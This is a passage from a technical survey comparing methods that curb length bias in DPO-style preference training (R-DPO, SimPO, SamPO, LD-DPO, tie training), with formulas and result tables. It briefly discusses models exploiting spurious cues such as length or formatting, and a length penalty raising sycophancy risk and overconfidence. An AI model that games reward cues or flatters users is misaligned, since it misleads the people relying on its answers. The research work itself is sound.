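For HH, the earlier estimate of $w$ was 0.00072, so a penalty of 0.01 is about 14 times too large. The calculation that predicted 184 tokens for ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.1 predicts about 10 tokens for R-DPO, but Park and colleagues found that their penalised models still wrote slightly more than the SFT model. Either the estimate is much too rough, or something other than a learned reward for length lengthened the answers. For example, a model that learns to give more detail will write more even if length itself is not rewarded.

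The right length penalty also depends on the dataset. In MultiPref, responses at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative win 73% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 0.99. A penalty of 0.005 per token roughly matches this, since it adds up to 1.0 over a 200-token difference. *BA-DPO* used that value because a penalty of 0.02 had reduced answers to 138 tokens, less than half their length before DPO.

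The variant that *BA-DPO* proposes learns the size of the correction during training. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\text{margin} + \theta\,\Delta\delta\big)$$

where $\Delta\delta$ is 1 if only the chosen response counts as long, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\theta$ stands for the annotators' bias, and there can be one for all annotators or one for each. The paper proves that the labels can't settle its average level. Raising the policy's reward for long responses by some amount and lowering every annotator's $\theta$ by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Whether annotators are biased towards length or are rewarding something valuable is therefore a judgement that the developer has to make, and R-DPO's $\alpha$ involves the same judgement.

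*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) learns the correction from extra pairs in which the longer response usually wins. A trigger phrase is added to the prompts of those pairs, so that the model prefers long answers only when the phrase is present. In the main training run, the strength of that triggered preference replaces R-DPO's length difference. With Llama-2-7B and UltraFeedback data containing 30% artificial length bias, answers averaged 363 tokens, compared with 407 for DPO. The win rate over the SFT model's answers was 48.9%, compared with 36.2% for DPO. A different noise-resistant variant had a win rate of 57.0% with answers averaging 450 tokens, so the judge may have been rewarding length.

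### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO divides each summed log-ratio by the length of its response:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*Tülu 3* recommended this form, which has since become common in open models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows the recommendation for models including OLMo 2, and uses a beta of 5 for seven of its eight models. The paper also describes DPO as inherently length-normalised, which is true of this variant but not of the original loss. *Limite 1B* also uses a beta of 5.

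Averaging gives every response the same total influence on the gradient, so each token in a 300-token response counts a third as much as each token in a 100-token response.

Averaging does not make the trained policy neutral about length. Suppose training succeeds and the averaged implicit reward equals $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Rearranging gives

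$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{|y|}{\beta}\,\big(r(x,y) + c(x)\big)\Big)$$

The length now multiplies the reward inside the exponent. If two equally good answers have $r + c = 0.1$ and beta is 5, the 100-token answer becomes $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as under the reference policy, while the 300-token answer becomes $e^6$, or 403, times as likely. When $r + c$ is below zero, the longer answer's probability falls by the larger factor. Ordinary DPO multiplies the reference probabilities of two answers with the same reward by the same factor, whatever their lengths.

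If longer responses win more often in the preference labels, the model can still reduce the averaged loss by becoming less likely to stop, or by starting answers in ways that lead to long ones. Averaging doesn't remove other cues either. Style seemed to interfere with learning in experiments by Curci and colleagues that used the averaged loss.

Evidence on the benefits of averaging is mixed. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes it as producing more concise answers and more stable training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* gives raw win rates for three models on the first version of AlpacaEval: 93.0%, 91.3% and 78.4% with the averaged loss, and 94.7%, 91.7% and 79.6% with ordinary DPO. The differences are small, and raw win rates could favour DPO simply because its answers were longer.

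*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its own variant significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It notes that dividing by length effectively lowers beta. An experiment that switches from sums to averages without choosing a new beta therefore changes both the normalisation and the effective beta.

### SimPO

With $\gamma$ for its target margin, the *SimPO* loss is

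$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO's training reward is meant to match the quantity that guides generation, average log probability, which involves no reference policy. The SimPO paper's DPO model gave the rejected response a higher average log probability in almost half of the training pairs where it gave the chosen response a higher implicit reward. The paper recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

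When $\gamma$ is 1, a pair with equal averages starts with a gradient weight of 0.73 instead of 0.50. The weight falls below 0.50 only when the chosen response leads by more than the target.

Removing the division by length from SimPO lowered the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral base model from 21.5% to 11.9% and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 32.1% to 19.1%. The answers also became long and repetitive. However, this is weak evidence about what dividing by length contributes to DPO. SimPO has no reference policy, so without the division it compares raw log probabilities, which might be −240 for a 300-token response and −80 for a 100-token one. DPO subtracts the reference model's log probabilities, which removes most of that difference.

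The size of the damage from removing length normalisation is also uncertain. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 30.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with SimPO without length normalisation, far above 19.1%. The model's raw win rate was 38.2%, which suggests that its answers were long. Differences in data or settings may explain the disagreement.

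The SimPO paper measured the rank correlation between average log probability and length on held-out responses. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The paper interprets the 0.82 as a tendency to exploit length, but notes that DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how long a model's responses are.

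The SimPO paper's claim that SimPO barely exploits length rests mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That model's answers averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. Since DPO didn't lengthen the answers either, the comparison can't show that SimPO prevents lengthening. Gemma-2-9B-it's answers grew 17% after SimPO, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters.

SimPO can also make answers too short. Lu and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B on HH, and the model's answers averaged 15 tokens. In one case, the dataset's preferred response offered to send some links, but the model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the SFT model's in 78.9% of comparisons. On TL;DR, the summaries averaged 32 tokens, some were ungrammatical, and the win rate was 33.3%. One possible reason is that a short stock reply can have a high average per-token probability,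 and SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model shifts toward such replies.

### SamPO and LD-DPO: changing which tokens count

SamPO, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, compares equal numbers of tokens. If the shorter response has $T_m$ tokens, SamPO draws $T_m$ tokens at random from the longer one and ignores the rest at that training step:

$$\text{margin} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t})}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T_m$$

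The sets $S_w$ and $S_l$ hold the sampled positions, and each token's probability still depends on all the text before it. Only sampled tokens contribute to the gradient. Averaged over the random draws, this margin equals $\beta T_m$ times the difference between the two mean log-ratios. SamPO is therefore close to length normalisation, but it adds some noise and its scale depends on the length of the shorter response.

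Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because averaging smooths away the variation between tokens. On Tulu2-13B, SamPO, their sampling method, had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% with answers of 339 tokens. Their version with rescaled averages controlled length better, with answers of 283 tokens, but its win rate was 14.5%, below DPO's 15.0% with 372 tokens.

On HH, SamPO cut Pythia's answers from DPO's 250 tokens to 113 and raised the win rate against the SFT model from 74.5% to 82.8%. On TL;DR, it raised the win rate from 61.0% to 65.7%, but its summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. A much simpler change, adding the ordinary supervised loss on chosen responses to DPO, had the highest win rate on HH, at 86.1%, with answers of 41 tokens, but its win rate on TL;DR was only 45.7%.

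Lu and colleagues also compared DPO and SamPO using human judges. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 pairs, and 30 annotators marked answers as acceptable or incorrect. DPO averaged 72.0% acceptable answers across reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play, and SamPO averaged 78.2%. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%. Annotators marked each answer by itself, so a preference for longer answers could affect the results less than if they had chosen between two answers.

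LD-DPO, the loss that Liu and colleagues tested in the ablation described earlier, keeps every token but gives less weight to the tail of the longer response. With $\lambda$ for the tail's weight, the modified log probability is

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le T_m} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t > T_m} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A $\lambda$ of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the tail. The gradient on each tail token is also scaled by $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues argue that a tail mixes a preference for verbosity with real preferences about content, and that $\lambda$ should remove the verbosity preference and keep the others. But the formula doesn't separate them, because it scales down a useful final paragraph as much as padding.

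With Llama3-8B-Instruct, answers got shorter quickly as $\lambda$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and more slowly below that. Benchmark scores peaked at 0.5. Liu and colleagues report answers 10–40% shorter than DPO's. In their AlpacaEval results, the reduction ranges from 8% to 39% across six models.

### One pair under six losses

The table uses the earlier pair of 300 and 100 tokens, in which every token's log probability has risen by 0.02. For each loss, it shows the number inside $\sigma$, including R-DPO's length term and SimPO's target, and the resulting gradient weight. Beta is 5 for the averaged loss, 2 for SimPO and 0.1 for the rest. R-DPO has an $\alpha$ of 0.01, SimPO a $\gamma$ of 1, and LD-DPO a $\lambda$ of 0.5, which applies to both the policy and the reference. For SimPO, both responses have the same average log probability.

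The last column shows how much a lower chance of stopping adds to the margin when the chosen response is the longer one. As in the earlier example, the model's chance of stopping after each token halves from 1 in 80 to 1 in 160.

| Loss | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Gradient weights | Gain from stopping less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.13 |
| R-DPO | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0.08 / 0.92 | 0.13 |
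| Length-normalised DPO | 0 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.02 |
| SimPO | −1 | −1 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.01 |
| SamPO (average draw) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.05 |
| LD-DPO | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.10 |

The averaged loss, SimPO and SamPO treat pairs alike whether the shorter or the longer response wins, as their designers intended. R-DPO controls length by giving pairs in which the shorter response wins eleven times the weight of pairs in which the longer one wins, which makes the total depend on length far more than it does in DPO.

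The equal weights in the averaged loss and SamPO also remove a correction that DPO provides. When length doesn't predict the label, DPO's unequal weights push a uniform change in token probabilities back towards zero.

Every number in the last column is positive, so under all six losses a model can fit a pair with a longer chosen response better by becoming less likely to stop. Pairs with a shorter chosen response have the opposite effect. If longer responses win more often, some incentive to write more remains even with averaging, sampling or a lighter tail. R-DPO can outweigh this incentive because it gives so much weight to the pairs in which the shorter response won.

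### Results on the same model, data and judge

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because the starting models, data and judges differ, so the table uses only comparisons within a single study. It shows the percentage of the length added by DPO that each method removed. A figure above 100% means answers were shorter than before training, and a negative figure means they were longer than DPO's.

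| Study and model | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, average of six models | 115% | 41% | 40% | 129% |
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu2-13B | 111% | 33% | 30% | – |
| *BA-DPO*, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 77% | – | −38% | – |
| *BA-DPO*, Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | – | −7% | – |

The first two rows use UltraFeedback and the last two use MultiPref. Lu and colleagues list their R-DPO baseline as "length-normed DPO" but cite Park and colleagues for it.

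R-DPO removed most or all of the added length in every row, while SamPO removed less than half in the first two and none in the last two. On Llama-3.1-8B, SamPO's average length was within the margin of error of DPO's, but on the smaller model its answers were clearly longer, at 421 tokens against DPO's 385. R-DPO's result on HH is an exception to its pattern, as Lu and colleagues give its average length as 246.28 tokens, against 250.07 for DPO. They give the same figure of 246.28 for an unrelated method, so it may be a copying error.

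LD-DPO made answers shorter than before training in all six of Liu and colleagues' models, and R-DPO did so in five. This is an improvement only if the starting models were already too wordy. *BA-DPO* instead measures how accurately the implicit reward predicts annotators' choices on new pairs. For the 0.5B model, DPO was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs with one long response than on other pairs. Under R-DPO this difference became −4 points, and the paper concludes that R-DPO inverted the bias. However, pairs with one long response may be harder to predict once length no longer helps, which would also make the difference negative.

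The next table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval as differences from DPO, in percentage points.

| Study and models | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimPO*, average of four models | +0.8 | +5.0 | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu2-13B | −1.6 | −7.2 | +2.6 | – |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct | +4.2 | +8.1 | +8.8 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, average of six models | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +3.6 |

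In each row, the study's proposed method scores best, which may be partly due to unequal tuning. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\lambda$ and appear to report the one that scored best on the same benchmarks, but they list only one setting for each competing method. Their $\alpha$ for R-DPO was 0.05, ten times the value in *BA-DPO*. SimPO's results vary the most, from 7 points below DPO to 8 points above it.

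The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 also come from researchers proposing their own variants. But *AdaDPO* (2026), which rebalances the gradients of the two responses, compares its method with DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and beta rather than relying on one favourable setting. Its method had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 combinations and the higher raw win rate in 9. No comparison of this kind covers all four methods in the table.

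Other scores suggest that shorter answers aren't necessarily worse. LD-DPO beat DPO on MT-Bench for all six models, and on Arena-Hard it scored 28.0% against DPO's 27.6% with answers 13% shorter. R-DPO scored below DPO on MT-Bench for five of the six models, possibly because the length penalty was too large. *BA-DPO* used a reward model as its judge. For the 8B models, the reward model ranked the methods in order of answer length, so its scores can't separate quality from length.

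### What success says about the cause

R-DPO's success is weak evidence about why DPO lengthens answers, since a large enough length penalty shortens them whatever the cause. Averaging and SamPO are more informative because they change the token sum and leave the labels unchanged. If the sum were the main cause, both should remove most of the added length. On Tulu2-13B, rescaled averages removed 81% of the added length. SamPO, which is nearly the same correction on average, removed only 30%, and it removed none on MultiPref, where annotators strongly favoured longer responses. The token sum therefore seems to contribute in some settings, but it can't be the whole explanation.

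The most useful evidence on simplicity bias comes from a second experiment in *BA-DPO*, which used a cue unrelated to quality. The experiment added a signature to the end of each UltraFeedback response and simulated annotators biased towards certain names. DPO raised the share of responses that the 0.5B model signed with a woman's name from 50% to 96%. The learned correction removed between 81% and 95% of the shift across two models and two kinds of name. On MultiPref, the same kind of correction removed only about half of the added length.

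The correction worked better for names than for length, even though a name in a fixed position is at least as easy to detect. This suggests that DPO lengthened answers mainly because of properties that length has and a name lacks, rather than because it over-relies on easy features. Longer answers often contain more useful content, each extra token adds a term to the sum, and the correction did not apply to length differences below a factor of 1.5.

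This is not a clean test of simplicity bias, because the correction is a single adjustable number. Training may change that number even more easily than it changes the network's response to a name, so the correction could absorb a bias that the network would otherwise have shown. A stricter test would estimate the annotators' weight on length with a linear model, fix $\alpha$ at that value and train on pairs matched for quality. If the token sum were also removed, an unbiased learner should write answers about as long as before.

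## Changing the data, and whether removing one cue strengthens another

A length penalty does little to reduce a model's preference for bold type, lists or a confident tone. R-DPO's extra term depends only on the number of tokens, and the asterisks around a bold phrase add perhaps two to four. At 0.005 per token, these tokens change the number inside the sigmoid by 0.02 at most. A developer could add a penalty for every cue, but would have to know the cues in advance, count them in each response and choose a coefficient for each.

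Changing the training pairs can affect many cues at once. For example, pooling generators weakens habits that separate one pair of models, even habits that nobody has identified. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which keeps the existing pairs and adds new ones that give the model evidence against the cues.

### Why random labels penalise only the cue

A tie pair holds two responses of equal quality that differ in surface cues, such as the same answer with and without bold type. A coin toss decides which response to mark as chosen, and the pair then enters the ordinary DPO loss. Nothing about the responses predicts a coin toss, so the model does best by giving both the same implicit reward. If its margin between them is $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

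$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]\;\approx\;\log 2+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

On a tied pair labelled by coin flip, a model with no preference has a loss of 0.69. A model with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31 when the coin flip matches its preference and 1.31 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.81. Ties therefore act as a penalty on the squared margin. Both responses have the same quality, so in the log-linear model this margin depends only on the weights of the cues. The penalty doesn't affect the weight on quality, whereas ordinary weight decay would shrink that too.

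Let $p$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, $\lambda_0$ the mean squared difference in each cue within ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same quantity within ties. If the cues are uncorrelated with each other in both sets, Moya and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\|\tilde\theta_s^{\text{with ties}}\|}{\|\tilde\theta_s^{\text{without}}\|}\;\le\;\frac{p\,\lambda_0}{p\,\lambda_0+(1-p)\,\sigma^2}$$

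With 75% ordinary pairs and a variance ratio $\sigma^2/\lambda_0$ of 5, the right side is $0.75/(0.75+1.25)$, so the weight on the cues falls to at most 37.5% of its former size. With a ratio of 1, the bound is weaker, at 75%. Because the differences are squared, one tie with twice the difference in a cue has the same effect as four ties with the original difference.

The proof also assumes that adding ties doesn't increase the combined effect of mean bias and correlation leakage on the cues. With one quality feature and one cue, the bound holds without that assumption. In the earlier example with a mean length difference of 0.15, ties in these proportions reduce the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.04 and raise the weight on quality from 0.33 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 it would have if length were not an input to the model.

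A reduction of this size could substantially affect output length. With 37.5% of the weight on length, the rough calculation for HH at a beta of 0.1 predicts about 102 tokens instead of 184.

The penalty applies to $\tilde\theta$, the model's departure from the reference policy. Ties can therefore stop DPO from strengthening a habit, but they can't remove one the model already has. A model that overuses headings before DPO will probably still overuse them afterwards.

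### Results on the hotel task

Moya and colleagues added ties to their hotel task, in which seven irrelevant attributes track each hotel's utility during training. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal utility. One of them, chosen at random, received the best values of the irrelevant attributes and the other received the worst. The paper calls these ties informative. For comparison, non-informative ties set the attributes according to utility, which should leave the two hotels with similar values. Ties made up 30% of the training pairs. (The paper's main text gives the share of ordinary pairs as 0.3, but its appendix shows that this is the share of ties.)

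| Training data | Cues as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With ties, a quarter of them informative | 89.40% | 83.40% | 83.20% |
| With ties, a tenth of them informative | 90.75% | 84.10% | 81.70% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

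Informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the correlation was reversed and did not change accuracy on familiar data. When the correlation was removed, all four kinds of tie data did about equally well, so large cue differences showed an advantage only under reversal.

The model trained with informative ties did better with reversed cues than with random ones. Reversed cues still track utility, so they barely differ between hotels of similar utility and mislead the model least on the closest choices. Random cues can differ widely between two such hotels, so they can do more harm to a model that still puts a little weight on the cues.

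A second set of runs varied the share of ties, with five random seeds at each setting. Accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% with no ties to about 75.5% when ties were 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they were half. Since accuracy increased at every step, the runs with 30% ties must have averaged less than 86.4%, so the 86.70% in the table is probably a slight overestimate.

In the experiment where a random network mixed the features, making 25% of the pairs ties reduced the accuracy gap between helpful and misleading cues from about 70 percentage points to 45. Accuracy under reversal rose from about 25% to 70%. By the earlier estimate, even an ideal classifier would have relied on the cue in that dataset, so the improvement doesn't show that the network had a simplicity bias. Ties worked there because they provided evidence that the cue doesn't matter, which the ordinary pairs lacked.

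### Choosing which ties to add

If a model already gives both responses in a tie the same implicit reward, training on that tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this fact to pick the most useful ties from a large pool. For a tie with margin $m$ and cue difference $d$, the gradient averaged over both labels is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

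They measure spurious reliance by the mean square of the cues' contribution to the margin before it is multiplied by beta. Call this $E$. The influence of a tie is the predicted fall in $E$ when a small amount of that tie joins the training data:

$$A=\frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\;K_s^{-1}d\big\rangle$$

$N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, and $K_s$ measures how sharply the DPO loss rises when the cue weights change and the other weights adjust. The influence can be negative. When several cues vary together, pushing against one can increase reliance on the others enough to raise the total.

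Influences add up as long as the ties have little total weight, so the best set of a given size is the ties with the highest scores. Computing the scores for a language model requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Ranking ties by the size of their margin takes less computation because it requires only the log probabilities of the two responses. Moya and colleagues prove that no other rule based on margins alone does better on average if cue differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary data.

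In a log-linear test, the predicted influence of single ties had the right sign 99.8% of the time and a relative error of 4.2%. The researchers then trained models with different numbers of ties and reversed the cues at test time. The table compares ties chosen by margin with random ties that gave similar or lower accuracy.

| Setting | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model | 100 | About 300 |
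| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, emojis | 500 | 750 |

Each hotel tie paired the winning hotel's profile with a copy that had another hotel's irrelevant attributes. With 500 ties, accuracy was 92.1% with the margin rule and 74.6% with random selection. In the emoji task, the chosen response was always the safer of two answers from a safety dataset. The researchers inserted emojis so that safer answers usually had more of them in training and fewer at test time. Each tie paired the safer answer with a copy that had no emojis. With 500 of these ties, accuracy was 68.4% with the margin rule and 59.3% with random selection. The margin rule also beat the influence estimates on this task, although the estimates take more computation.

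The advantage shrinks as the selection grows to include most of the pool. The method also requires extra computation that the number of ties doesn't reflect, because a developer must first train an ordinary DPO model, use it to score every candidate and then train again from the start. When ties are easy to generate, adding more random ones may be simpler.

### Rewriting responses

Counterfactual augmentation edits a response to change one cue while keeping its content fixed. A script can do this by stripping emojis or bold type. Lengthening an answer is harder, because the added words are either padding or new content.

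When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested rewrites, people usually preferred the shorter versions and the more structured ones. Labelling these pairs at random would teach a model that padding is harmless and that structure has no value. A developer therefore has to decide which of the readers' preferences to treat as spurious before building such pairs.

Ties reduce the weight on quality less when the tied responses are closer in quality. In the log-linear model, suppose that 25% of the pairs are ties and that quality and the cues are uncorrelated. If the mean squared difference in quality among the ties is a tenth of that in ordinary pairs, the weight on quality falls by about 3%. If it is the same as in ordinary pairs, the weight falls by 25%. Moya and colleagues simulated near-ties with small differences in quality, as in the first case, and found that the weight on the cues still fell sharply.

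Always marking the padded response as rejected, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, trains a model to penalise length instead of ignoring it. In the earlier example, the optimal weight on length is 0.13. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are edits that change length by one unit. The weight falls to 0.09 if these pairs are labelled at random, and to −0.52 if the longer version is always rejected. With the longer version always rejected, about 5% of such pairs would have been enough to cancel the preference for length, so their number needs the same careful tuning as R-DPO's penalty. Random labels have a weaker effect but are safer, because they never reverse the sign of the weight in this two-feature model.

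Ties can also help when nobody knows which cues matter. In their original account of tie training, Moya and colleagues suggest building ties from responses to other prompts. Two answers about cooking, for example, are equally useless replies to a question about tax, but they differ in length, format and tone. A related method, RRM, adds neutral pairs when training reward models, though with soft labels instead of random ones.

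The hotel and emoji experiments did train models with DPO, but the researchers had planted the cues and knew how to change them. Accuracy in both tasks is based on which of two given options a model favours. It is still unknown whether ties would shorten a model's own answers or reduce their use of bold type.

### What happens to the other cues

Longer answers tend to contain more bold type, and this overlap affects what a model learns when a developer suppresses only one of these cues. Suppose a log-linear model has features for length and bold type but not for quality. Each cue has a mean difference of 0.15 in favour of the chosen response and a second moment of 1, and their cross-moment is 0.5. The table gives the optimal weights, multiplied by beta, for ordinary DPO and four changes to it. Both rows with ties use 25% ties and a variance ratio of 5.

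| Change | Weight on length | Weight on bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R-DPO penalty of 0.20 per unit of length | 0 | 0.20 |
| Length hidden from the model | 0 | 0.30 |
| Ties that differ only in length | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Ties that differ in both cues independently | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Adding tied pairs that differ only in length makes the model rely more on bold type. The model previously used length to predict some of the labels, and it now partly uses bold type instead because the two are correlated. R-DPO avoids this because its penalty term still accounts for the part of the labels that length explains during training. Tied pairs that differ in both cues reduce the weights on both. The calculation includes no preference for simplicity, so a stronger second cue is not by itself a sign of simplicity bias.

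Suppressing a cue may also shift weight to quality, as in the example where quality's weight rose from 0.33 to 0.38. Suppression is harmful only if the weight shifts to another cue instead.

Penalising length can change other features of the model's output even when the learned weights on other cues stay the same. It makes short answers more likely, along with the features they usually have. Bold type should become rarer, and confident statements may become more common because caveats take up words.

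### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on prompts from UltraFeedback. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork model supplied the rewards, from which the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

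| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the changes.

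The paper concludes that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, an outcome it calls reward bias substitution. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a model trained to be brief may drop its caveats and reason less before it answers, even if the reward model does not favour confidence. Repeating the run with a reward model whose scores do not depend on confidence would help to separate the two. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the loss of accuracy is the more serious result.

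A correlation between two cues doesn't reliably predict how changing one will affect the other. In 14,375 answers by eight models to people describing personal conflicts, those that sided with the writer were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This suggests that a length penalty could increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but sycophancy showed no significant change in the GRPO runs.

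The researchers also retested two published methods for removing length bias from reward models, sampling several answers per prompt and keeping the one with the highest corrected reward. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, one method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference in either direction. This is overcorrection, but the test didn't track other cues, so it can't show whether correcting for length strengthened any of them.

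None of these experiments trained a model with DPO, but the paper extends its framework to DPO's implicit reward by mathematical argument. Its survey of 30 studies on reducing bias in preference learning covers DPO methods, including R-DPO, but none of the 30 reported enough about other cues in the optimised model's output to rule out substitution.

A theorem in the paper shows that scores on a fixed set of responses can't establish whether removing one cue strengthens another. It constructs four cases with the same reward, correction and test responses, so their test scores are identical. Only the reference policy differs. After optimisation, one case is a clean success, one is a success that also strengthens another cue, one is a harmful substitution and one is an overcorrection. Researchers evaluating DPO therefore need to sample the model's own answers and measure length, formatting,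 confidence and correctness together, as well as checking the corrected implicit reward on held-out pairs.

### Which cue should take over

If DPO favours length because it is simple, removing length should make the model rely on the next easiest cue that predicts the label. Shah and colleagues' networks behaved similarly when the data had no linear feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research on supervised learning in which suppressing one shortcut increased reliance on another.

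The linear model instead predicts that the weight moves to whichever features best replace length's contribution to predicting the labels, however hard they are to extract. Bold type is easy to detect and correlated with length, so either account could explain a rise in bold type. The GRPO result doesn't distinguish between them, because confidence is harder to detect than formatting and the main results don't cover bold type or lists. The SimPO adapter that Ferrao and colleagues retrained without style features doesn't either, because it is unclear whether the features that replaced them concerned substance or style.

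A direct test could plant two cues in DPO data alongside length. The two cues would predict the label equally well and correlate equally with length, but one would be easy to detect, such as an emoji at the start, and the other hard, such as an even number of sentences. The test would then add ties that differ only in length. The linear account predicts that reliance on the two planted cues will increase equally, provided that the model can detect both and trains for long enough. Simplicity bias predicts that reliance on the emoji will increase more.
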